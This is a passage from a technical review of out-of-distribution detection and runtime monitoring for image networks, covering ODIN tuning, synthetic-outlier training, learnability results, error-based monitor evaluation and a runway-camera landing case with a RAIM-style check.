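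If a person spends a minute on each flag, they'll work for more than 800 hours to find 80 outliers. A runway camera suits the detector better, because the system can skip a flagged image and wait for the next one. The system loses 5% of its images, and the share of outliers falls from 1 in 10,000 of all images to about 1 in 47,500 of those it accepts.

If the detector accepts 99.9% of normal inputs instead, the false alarms drop to about 1,000. If it then catches 50 outliers, one flag in 21 is real, but the system accepts 50 outliers instead of 20. The builder can use normal data to find how many false alarms each threshold produces, but not how many outliers it catches.

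### Settings that carry knowledge of outliers

Most detectors have other settings besides the threshold, and tuning them is where knowledge of outliers tends to get in. The standard example is ODIN, a method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It changes the maximum probability in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

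It also moves every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that raises this score:

x̃ = x − ε × sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The step tends to raise the scores of normal images more than those of outliers, which makes the two easier to separate.

ODIN's developers held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, tried 10 temperatures (T) and 21 step sizes (ε) on them, and kept the combination that missed the fewest outliers. They then tested the detector on the rest of each dataset. Valentin correctly cites the ODIN paper as an example of setting a threshold from normal data, but T and ε came from labelled outliers.

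The ODIN paper concludes that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant, and most of its results support this. For one network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector missed 7.5% of shrunken ImageNet pictures when tuned on any of six outlier sets. When tuned on a seventh set, cropped pictures of scenes, it missed 14.9%.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tunes the detector without outliers or class labels. It fixes the temperature T at 1,000, tries six values of ε and keeps the one that gives normal images the highest total score, so the same setting is used for all outlier datasets. The method still relies on some knowledge of outliers. Tests on outliers in the original ODIN work had shown that large temperatures work well, and ε is chosen to maximise the score of normal images because outliers had been observed to respond less.

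Hsu and colleagues also changed the classifier, starting from the fact that its probabilities take for granted that the input is normal:

p(class | normal, x) = p(class and normal | x) / p(normal | x)

If an outlier has a 10% chance of being normal and a 9% chance of being a normal cat, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%. One method therefore computes each logit as a quotient, hᵢ(x)/g(x), where hᵢ(x) is meant to reflect the chance that the input is a normal member of class i, and g(x) the chance that it is normal. The method uses the largest hᵢ(x) as the score. Training doesn't force hᵢ(x) and g(x) to take on these meanings, but the quotient structure makes it easier.

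The table shows the percentage of outliers caught by detectors that accept 95% of normal images. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The tuned Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers using weights fitted to labelled outliers, while the untuned one weights all layers equally.

| Outliers | ODIN, tuned on these outliers | ODIN, normal data only | Mahalanobis, tuned on these outliers | Mahalanobis, normal data only | New classifier, normal data only |
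|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 70.6 | 35.3 | 82.5 | 43.3 | 77.0 |
| Shrunken ImageNet pictures | 42.6 | 59.4 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| Shrunken pictures of scenes | 41.2 | 64.0 | 91.4 | 82.6 | 93.8 |

On house numbers, both older methods caught about half as many outliers without access to outlier examples. The tuned figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain why ODIN did better without tuning in the other two rows. The new classifier caught more outliers than either tuned method in those rows, so a detector can do well without outlier labels, at least on these small images.

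The problem hasn't gone away. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, report that current benchmarks still supply outliers for tuning, and that the ranking of leading detectors can change with the set used. Their alternative takes its outliers from the normal data:

1. Leave out a few classes at random and train the network on the others.
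2. Tune the detector to separate images of the left-out classes from the rest.
3. Repeat this with other left-out classes, and choose the settings that work best on average.
4. Use these settings with the original network, which learned from all the classes.

With ten classes, for example, the builder might leave out dogs and trucks in one round and ships and frogs in the next. Mondal and colleagues compared this method with tuning on random noise and on slightly altered normal images. It did consistently better for detectors with many settings and about as well for detectors with few. It requires training the network several more times and assumes that the best settings for the partial networks also suit the full one.

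The runway task has no classes to leave out, but a builder could leave out a range of offsets, as in the hold-out test for feature collapse under Criterion 2. The builder would train on aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline and tune the detector to flag those between 8 and 10 metres from it. This would not show whether the same settings would catch a photograph of a motorway.

Park and colleagues avoid the retraining. They mask some of the logits of normal images to create stand-ins for outliers, and use these to decide how strongly to rescale the representation.

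Even a detector with no settings to tune can encode a guess about outliers. Some methods reshape the representation before scoring it, such as by clipping very large values or replacing small ones with zero. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate the best reshaping for an assumed distribution of outliers and show that it changes with the assumption. Clipping large values suits noisy outliers, while zeroing small values suits outliers with more extreme values. Using a published rule of this kind therefore means accepting the assumption about outliers behind it.

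### Training with made-up outliers

The methods above leave the model's training alone or change only its structure. Another approach shows the model artificial outliers during training and penalises it for treating them as normal. Du writes the goal as minimising the sum of two risks:

R_accuracy + α × R_reliability

Here R_accuracy measures errors on normal inputs, R_reliability measures how badly the model separates normal inputs from outliers, and α sets their relative weight. The methods differ mainly in how they make the outliers.

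**Sampling the edge of the representation.** VOS, short for "virtual outlier synthesis", samples outliers from the model's representations instead of generating images. It treats the representations of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and samples points where the cloud is thin. For example, suppose a class's representation consists of two independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one random draw in 460 lands more than 3.5 units from the centre. Keeping only those draws gives a thin ring of outliers around the class. Training then raises the energy of these outliers.

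This takes little compute, but real representations may not form bell-shaped clouds. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this assumption is often inadequate. In their comparison on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, VOS had an AUROC of 0.825 for outliers that resemble the known classes, the same as the energy score of an ordinary network trained without outliers.

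**Replacing the object and keeping the scene.** Yoon and colleagues' own method, SONA, edits a training image with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. SONA adds noise to the image, then guides the noise removal in three ways. It steers away from the original class in the regions that show that class most clearly, and back towards the original image in the regions where the class matters least. It also steers towards a new class, except in the regions it is meant to preserve.

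SONA finds these parts by running the generator with and without the class name and comparing the two noise estimates, which differ most on the object and least on the background. In one example from the paper, SONA turns a barn into an airliner. Steering the whole image uniformly worked much less well.

The classifier then learns to assign equal probability to every class for these images, and a penalty discourages it from representing an outlier similarly to its source image. The AUROC was 0.884 for outliers similar to the known classes and 0.959 for very different ones, compared with 0.825 and 0.910 for VOS. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 86.5%.

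**Destroying the decisive features.** A method from 2026 needs no image generator. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, computes how much each pixel of a training image x influences the score z_y of its correct class, and adds a large multiple s of this gradient to the image:

x′ = x + s × ∂z_y/∂x

The change is largest on the pixels that matter most, so it destroys the object and leaves the background mostly intact. It also raises the score of the correct class, so the model tends to be confident about an image that no longer shows the object, a tendency that training can correct.

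Subtracting the gradient also ruins the object, but it lowers the class score, which makes the outlier too easy to detect. When Regmi trained a classifier on some types of car and tested it on others, the detector missed 40.8% of the unfamiliar cars with addition, 60.2% with subtraction, and 63.8% when the decisive pixels were shuffled instead. As in SONA, the model learns to give every class equal probability on the artificial images. Regmi also rescales every representation to a fixed length to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

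### Do made-up outliers satisfy the criterion?

Valentin's thesis doesn't settle this. Like the doctored copies in the hiding test under Criterion 1, made-up outliers are labelled as outliers, even though making them requires no real outliers.

The three methods differ in what else they need. VOS uses only the training data and its class labels. SONA uses a generator trained on a vast range of other images, and Yoon and colleagues took its new classes from the 800 ImageNet categories outside their 200. None of those 800 appeared among the similar outliers used for testing, and prompts from another source worked nearly as well, but SONA still doesn't build a detector from normal data alone. Regmi's outliers come entirely from the training images, but in the tests on birds, faces, cars and aircraft, the network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many other things. Regmi trained the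 network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Each method also relies on an assumption about what outliers look like, and the detector may overfit to it. VOS assumes that outliers lie just beyond the edge of the known classes in the representation, which is wrong under feature collapse. SONA assumes unfamiliar objects in familiar surroundings, and Regmi's method assumes familiar surroundings without the familiar object.

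In the runway example, SONA might replace the runway with a road between the same fields, and a version of Regmi's method for regression might erase the sidelines. Images without sidelines would be useful practice for Criterion 1. Neither method would imitate a smeared lens, and we can't tell from normal data alone whether the trained detector would flag one.

All three would therefore fail a strict reading of Criterion 6, but a more practical reading would allow them if the builder states the guess and then tests the detector on outliers that don't fit it.

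### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, described under Criterion 3, trains a model with extra real outliers, such as photographs from another dataset. It does not meet Criterion 6, but artificial outliers are usually compared against it, and one might expect real outliers to work better.

In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure was better than an ordinary classifier's confidence at detecting outliers similar to the known classes, with an AUROC of 0.848 compared with 0.833. It did slightly worse on very different outliers, with 0.890 compared with 0.901.

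Regmi's results vary much more. The table gives the percentage of outliers that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of normal images. In the Waterbirds and CelebA columns, the outliers share features, such as the background, that are associated with a particular class in the training images. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, so an outlier might show water without a water bird.

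| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence score | 60.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| VOS | 57.7 | 54.7 | 53.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| Regmi's method | 11.4 | 42.6 | 29.9 |

Outlier exposure nearly halved the missed detections on Waterbirds, where the extra images were photographs of cars. On CelebA, it missed every outlier and did far worse than no outlier training. Regmi suggests that external images may lack the misleading features of the normal data, so training on these images doesn't teach the model to ignore those features. Images made from the training data keep the misleading background, which fits the results on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the outliers in both tests are the kind that Regmi's method imitates, so the tests are favourable to it.

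## What normal data cannot tell a detector, and how to test one

All the detectors under Criterion 6 compute their scores from a model that learned its features for another task. Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula cannot fix this. People usually want such a detector to give the probability that an input came from a different distribution, but a distance score measures only how unusual the representation is, and a confidence score measures only how unsure the classifier is between known classes.

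### Features that training gave no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified those three classes with 95% accuracy but could hardly detect dogs as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.537).

To see whether larger networks also lack the necessary features, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of outliers: unfamiliar objects (a set called ImageNet-OOD), textures, and photographs of plants and animals. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the representations of normal inputs from those of outliers. Because it uses labelled outliers, which Criterion 6 rules out, this classifier gives a rough ceiling for any score computed from the same representations. Even so, it could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder outlier sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining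 error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear score might use differences that a linear classifier can't.

Detectors also lose accuracy because they can't identify which learned features distinguish outliers. Suppose a representation has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one kind of outlier shifts a single feature by 3. A Mahalanobis distance that uses only that feature has an AUROC of about 0.97. With all 100 features, the ordinary variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67.

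Li and colleagues measured this loss by tuning the Mahalanobis distance on the same outliers used to test it. They found the main directions of variation in the normal and outlier representations together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best AUROC on those outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformer networks, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But tuning on one outlier set can harm detection on another. In one transformer, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detection of textures and of plants and animals significantly worse.

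### Unsure about the class, or unfamiliar with the input

Confidence scores can also be low for normal images and high for outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal photographs. Across 14 networks and the three outlier sets, a threshold on the maximum probability that accepts 95% of normal images also accepted 66.5% of outliers on average.

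The same holds for text. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal sentence pairs, it also accepted about 95% of pairs from a different collection, which is no better than flagging pairs at random.

### Ensembles, outliers in training, larger models and generative models

Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies and found that each helps in some cases without solving the problem.

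**Ensembles.** Disagreement between plausible models shrinks as normal data accumulate, because the data leave less doubt about which model is right (Criterion 4 covers a related collapse). Li and colleagues approximated an ensemble by varying the last layer of a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the ensemble got worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of a single model. With unlimited normal data, the disagreement would vanish even though outliers would still exist.

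**Training with outliers.** The gains from outlier exposure (see Criterion 3) did not extend to handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as extra outliers. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on normal images, and by more than 10% on shifted versions of familiar classes. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for outliers similar to the examples in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

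**Larger models.** The largest of twelve networks compared was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on images from across the internet. Even with that network, the linear classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation on ImageNet-OOD, and the best score that needs no outliers fell further short. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection generally improved with accuracy on normal images. It jumped for networks whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from, because those networks had already seen pictures of the "unfamiliar" kinds.

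**Generative models.** A generative model can estimate the probability density p(x) of normal data, but the probability that x is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x | outlier)/p(x), and normal data provide only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores inputs by their distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the normal data far to the left gives inputs higher outlier scores the further right they are, and reaches 0.92, the best possible value in this example.

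This example shows that a better density model can be a worse detector, but it is a weak reason to prefer the bad model. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08 and the accurate model's would still be 0.86. A builder who doesn't know where the outliers lie has good reason to choose the accurate model.

A harder problem for density models is deciding which differences matter. Suppose half of the normal pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will treat every dog as 100 times more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. Real image generators have a similar problem. One trained on ImageNet could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures it had never seen, and using its training loss as an outlier score failed to detect them.

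### How much of this applies to the six criteria

Valentin's criteria don't aim to detect a different distribution, so part of the argument doesn't apply to them. Li and colleagues count it as an error to flag a normal photograph with several objects, but for Valentin an input should have one clear answer, so a detector may rightly flag an image with two adjacent runways. The result on sentence pairs also looks less alarming by Valentin's criteria. Those outliers came from image captions but posed the same task, so the model may have answered many of them correctly, in which case accepting them was right. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and a good one might flag the harmless eagle on the runway.

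The argument about missing features applies fully because Criteria 1 and 2 both depend on features such as the presence of a runway, which never varies in training (see Criterion 2).

Disentanglement makes the problem worse. If Valentin's model works as intended, its two content numbers encode only the offset and the yaw. A detector that reads only these numbers can't detect a smeared lens unless the smear changes them or their spread. Otherwise, it would also need the style numbers or a separate network such as the domain filter under Criterion 2.

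### When detection is learnable

Learning theorists have asked whether any algorithm can learn OOD detection from normal data alone, even an unlimited amount. They call the problem learnable if some such algorithm can get as close as required to the best possible detector for every pair of normal and outlier distributions that the problem allows. Learnability therefore depends on which pairs are allowed.

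Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection is not learnable if every pair of normal and outlier distributions is allowed, because the two may overlap. They also proved that, even without overlap, detection using ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They found favourable cases, such as outlier images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

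A lack of overlap between normal data and outliers is not enough, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny hole in the normal distribution that contains outliers. For example, 1,000 normal examples might be scattered between 0 and 1, with none at exactly 0.5003. The normal distribution might include that value, or it might have a hole there.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which further assumptions rule out such cases. They distinguish between problems where the number of examples an algorithm needs to succeed depends on the distribution, and problems where one fixed number is enough for every allowed distribution.

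| Assumption | Learnable eventually | A fixed number of examples is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and outlier regions don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal inputs or the outliers have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
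| No overlap, convex, and the normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the normal region has a limited size |

A simple algorithm works for the case in the second row. If every outlier lies more than τ away from every normal input, then anything within τ of a training example must be normal. The detector accepts those inputs and flags the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour score with a threshold of τ. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the normal region.

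Covering that region can take an impossible amount of data. If the region is a square ten gap-widths across, a few dozen well-placed examples are enough, but a cube of the same width in 20 dimensions takes more than 10²¹. This is a good reason to use the compact representation that Criterion 2 requires, although that representation helps only if it preserves the gap between normal inputs and outliers. The gap also depends on the outliers, so normal data can't show whether it exists or how wide it is.

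### When detectors trained without class labels must fail

Training without labels might seem safer if labels make a network ignore whatever doesn't help to predict them. Many detectors learn from a substitute task instead, such as matching two altered copies of the same image or predicting how far an image has been rotated, and then measure distances in the resulting representation.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such a detector can also be blind. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, where the substitute task depends only on x₁ and the classes that separate normal inputs from outliers depend only on x₂. If training discards everything the task doesn't need, as in domain feature collapse (see Criterion 2), the representation z contains no information about x₂, so no score computed from z can detect an unfamiliar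 class. Choosing different normal classes doesn't help, because that choice also depends on x₂ and carries no information about x₁.

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, but a little information is not much better than none. Suppose a detector has to separate two equally common groups, which takes 1 bit of information. If the representation contains only 0.1 bits about the group, Fano's inequality implies that the detector is wrong at least 32% of the time.

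Yang and colleagues tested this by choosing a random quarter of a dataset's classes as outliers and training on the rest, so the outliers differ from the normal images only in class. The table gives the AUROC for facial expressions, car models and kinds of food.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, confidence score | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
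| Predicting rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Redrawing masked parts of the image | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

Most of the detectors without labels were close to chance. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because the captions it learned from often name the make and model of a car or the kind of food. Few captions describe facial expressions this way. The labelled classifier did better on faces, but at the usual threshold it still missed 88% of the unfamiliar expressions.

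Detectors without labels do much better when the outliers come from a different dataset. Most benchmarks choose outliers this way, so they can hide the failure. Yang and colleagues also point out that no dataset can include future cases. A collection of diseases made today lacks those that doctors have yet to discover, and scans of these new diseases may look much like scans of familiar ones.

The theorem does not count against Criterion 6, because the criterion allows class labels. Valentin's model also does not meet the theorem's strict condition, because its paired images share an offset or a yaw, so the training task depends on the features that matter.

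### A test that uses outliers without learning from them

Valentin allows labelled outliers for evaluation, on condition that the results never influence how the builder tunes the detector. The thesis's checks for ensembles (see Criterion 4) work for any other score too:

1. Decide on acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections. Set the threshold from normal data and freeze the detector.
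2. Run the detector on the normal data. Have a person look at every flagged input, find out what caused the flag, and count the false alarms.
3. Run it on easy normal inputs, such as images taken in good conditions. It should flag far fewer of these than the acceptable rate.
4. Run it on every available set of outliers and count the missed detections.

In step 2, normal data that the detector hasn't seen give a fairer estimate of the false-alarm rate than the training data, although Valentin uses both. Inspecting only flagged inputs misses damaged ones that the detector accepts (see Criterion 1), so it would also help to inspect a random sample of accepted inputs.

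If the builder changes the score after seeing a bad result in Step 4, those outliers have become tuning data, and only fresh outliers can show whether the change helped in general. The builder should therefore hold some outlier sets back. They should also check that none of the outliers appeared in the model's pretraining data, as happened with ImageNet-21K.

The outlier sets should cover different kinds of outliers, since the features that work best for one kind can work poorly for another. The criteria suggest what to collect for the runway. The invented results below show why each kind needs its own row.

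| Outliers | Number | Accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without a runway | 2,400 | 0 | 0% |
| Runway images with a hidden sideline | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Images through a smeared lens | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| Aircraft 10 to 14 metres off the centreline | 300 | 96 | 32% |
| All | 3,300 | 135 | 4% |

If the acceptable miss rate is 5%, the detector passes on the pooled figure only because easy photographs make up most of the test. It accepts a third of the aircraft outside the permitted range. Small sets also limit what a good result can show. Even if the detector had accepted none of 300 smeared images, its true miss rate on such images could still plausibly be 1%.

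False alarms and misses need separate figures because they have different consequences and the evidence for them differs in quality. An AUROC combines them into one number and averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in a cockpit.

### Why "accepted means safe" resists testing

Valentin calls this the hardest of the claims to establish empirically. The builder can measure the false alarm rate as precisely as necessary by collecting more normal inputs, but there is no population of outliers to sample for measuring the miss rate. A miss rate of 4% on hidden sidelines applies only to the way somebody hid them, and a collection of known outliers leaves out the unknown ones.

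The share of accepted inputs that are safe also depends on how often each kind of outlier occurs, which a test can't determine. With the miss rates above, 1,000 images from a camera with a smeared lens would include about 90 accepted outliers, while 1,000 from a clean camera might include none.

This is why Valentin relies on the design of the ensemble (see Criterion 4). Learning theory supports the general approach, since each positive result in the table above depends on an assumption about normal inputs and outliers that the builder has to justify from knowledge of the task. More flights would also provide evidence if another instrument recorded the true position, but only about the conditions in which the aircraft flew.

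### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector, which they call a monitor, exists to stop wrong outputs, not to identify outliers. They therefore propose counting how many wrong outputs it stops and how many correct ones it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard for inputs from any distribution.

To show that the two standards differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect outlier detector, which flags every outlier and accepts every normal input. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of outliers: new classes, altered images, and images an attacker has manipulated to fool the network. When the outliers were new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because networks also make mistakes on normal inputs. It did worse on altered and manipulated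 images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The size of this gap depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 normal images and is then given 10,000 images of new classes. It must get all the new images wrong, so it makes 10,800 errors, and a perfect outlier detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. With only 100 outliers, which is closer to ordinary use, the detector catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11%.

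The choice of standard also changed which of six real monitors looked best. One monitor, which draws boxes around the training representations and flags anything outside them, caught the most errors but did not stand out when Guérin and colleagues scored it on detecting outliers. For the other five, they chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test data, so a builder without labelled outliers should expect worse results from those monitors.

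They also found a simple improvement that needs only normal data, which is to leave misclassified training images out when fitting the boxes. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Including these makes the boxes larger, so that they enclose regions where the network fails. Excluding them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed at 68%.

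In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give the counts names suited to safety work. Safety gain measures the dangerous outputs that the monitor stops, residual hazard measures those it lets through, and availability cost measures the correct outputs it rejects. They also argue that any monitor that uses a model's internal features or outputs should be tested this way, including most methods presented as OOD detectors. An unusual representation may come from an unusual input or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

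Valentin's definition also concerns the model's output, but it sometimes leads to a different result. In the table, an error above 1 metre counts as wrong.

| Estimate of the offset | By errors | By Valentin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m off, stated as ± 3 m, retrained models agree | flag | accept |
| 0.2 m off, retrained models scatter over 10 m | accept | flag |
| 2.5 m off, stated as ± 0.5 m, retrained models agree | flag | flag |

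In the first row, Valentin's verdict is better for a flight controller that uses the interval. The second row is less clear. Valentin treats the good estimate as luck, but luck would be a poor explanation if one network were accurate on hundreds of such images. An operator who flies only that network could then reasonably accept those images.

Counting errors is much easier than applying Valentin's definition, which requires several retrained models. But even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, so a single miss proves nothing. A workable compromise is to apply Valentin's standard to each kind of accepted image as a group, by counting how often the true value lies outside the 99% interval and comparing this with the expected 1%. Photographs without a runway have no true offset, so every one the detector accepts has to count as a miss.

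(The term "out-of-model-scope" has since acquired another meaning. Guérin and colleagues use it for inputs that a model gets wrong, while Valentin and colleagues use it for inputs whose representation lacks the features that the prediction relies on. An input can meet either condition without the other.)

An error count depends on which images are in the test, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with unknown inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend including outliers in the test.

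### No detector wins everywhere

Choosing the detector with the best published results is unlikely to spare a builder much of this work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and found that the best ones change with the network, the training method and the kind of outlier. They trained a convolutional network in three ways and fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, using four sets of small photographs. They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the normal images in the representation of a separate model, CLIP. Their main measure is based on how many wrong answers remain among the accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds.

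Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes on normal images. For near outliers, the convolutional networks did best with scores based on the raw logits, such as the energy score. For more distant outliers, the best scores often compared the representation with class averages or with the boundaries between classes. For the transformer, the best scores often instead measured how much of a representation is lost when it is rebuilt from the main directions of the normal data.

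Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these changes to neural collapse (see Criterion 2). Scores that use class averages and boundaries do better when the classes are tight, while scores based on reconstruction do better when they are loose. Tightness can be measured on training data, so they tried to predict which scores would work well from eight such measurements. They fitted the predictor to results from one convolutional architecture, then applied it to networks of another, using no outliers for the new networks.

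On average it recommended about 8 of the 22 scores. The best score on this shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, reducing the shortfall by 55% for near outliers and 80% for far ones. Part of this gain comes from having several scores to pick from, since random shortlists of the same length also beat the best fixed score, though by less. The builder would still have to choose one score from the list without outliers.

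The method also stopped working on networks less like those it had learned from. For fine-tuned transformers and for a set of 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist was about as good. The predictor had learned from other networks' results on real outliers, so the choice still relies on some outlier data, even though the builder uses none. All the networks were image classifiers, and several of the leading scores need logits or class averages, which a model that estimates an aircraft's offset doesn't have.

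## A worked case: estimating an aircraft's position from a runway camera

The landing systems that Valentin later built at Stanford with A³, an Airbus company, use almost none of the model that the thesis proposes. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on labelled runway pictures, without paired images, a decoder or an ensemble. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and gives an uncertainty for each, and a separate solver computes the aircraft's position from them, whereas the thesis's model estimates a sideways offset and a yaw directly from the image. Because the runway has a known shape, the system can check whether the four corners are consistent with each other.

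### From an image to a position

The original pictures are about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the runway often fills only a small part of them. The network therefore receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contains the whole runway. If the runway is too large for the crop, the program repeatedly halves the image's resolution until the runway fits. Valentin and colleagues used the labels to place these crops, but a real system would need another network to find the runway first.

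For each corner, the network gives every cell of a coarse grid a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the cell positions. If a quarter of the weight is on column 3 and three quarters on column 4, the estimated column is 3.75, so the estimate can be much finer than the grid. But when two places look equally likely, the estimate falls between them, where there is no corner.

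The network also outputs a standard deviation σ for each corner's horizontal and vertical position. Training uses a loss that, in its standard form for one coordinate, is

error²/(2σ²) + log σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2 for σ = 1, about 1.2 for σ = 2 and about 1.5 for σ = 4. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so overestimating or underestimating the uncertainty increases it.

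The solver estimates six unknowns: three for the aircraft's position and three for its roll, pitch and yaw. Any guess at these six numbers determines where the corners should appear in the image, because their positions on the ground are known. The solver adjusts the guess until the expected corners are as close as possible to the ones the network found, giving more weight to corners with a small σ.

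Valentin and colleagues tested this with three pretrained networks. For comparison, they also tested each network with ordinary output layers in place of the weighted average. The table shows the average error on validation images.

| Network | Weighted average | Ordinary output layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.80 pixels | 1.46 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 0.65 pixels | 2.50 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 0.50 pixels | 10.59 pixels |

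The models process 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. For the smallest network, the typical predicted σ was about 1 pixel. Its uncertainties were slightly too narrow, hence the suggestion to widen them by about 20% (see Criterion 5).

### The images behind these results

The pictures come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset built mostly from Google Earth images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) describes several limits of this first version. Its synthetic images all come from one tool and show good weather, and some of the approach positions are unrealistic. It also covers only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

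Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. An error of half a pixel is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the network will be at an airport that was not in its training data.

The new version contains around 110,000 images from three collections of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. It covers 260 busy airports and reserves about half of them for testing. Bougacha and colleagues used it to train networks for the first step, finding the runway in the full image. A network trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source. The network trained on all five sources had the best average result. There is little reason to expect a network that does poorly on another simulator's images to do well on images from a real camera.

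The dataset also marks whether the aircraft is inside a permitted approach cone, which runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the start of the runway and extends 3 degrees to either side. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside this cone. Training on the cone alone did not teach the network to reject other runways, as it still found 4,632 of 8,178 for which the aircraft was slightly outside.

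The four-corner system makes the range easier to enforce. Its solver can output any position, so if the corners are right, it places an aircraft 12 metres off the centreline at about 12 metres, and a rule can flag that estimate as out of range.

### A check borrowed from satellite navigation

Because the stated uncertainties may be wrong on unfamiliar images (see Criterion 5), Valentin and colleagues add a separate check. They adapted it from Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and its clock error, so a fifth gives it a spare measurement. If one satellite's clock has jumped, the five measurements usually don't fit any single position, so the receiver can detect a fault.

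The four corners also provide more than the minimum. They have two coordinates each, which makes 8 measurements for 6 unknowns. The check has four steps:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. From that position, compute where the known runway corners should appear in the image.
3. Divide each gap between an expected and a found coordinate by its stated σ, square the results and add them up to get the mismatch s.
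4. Flag the image if s is above a threshold.

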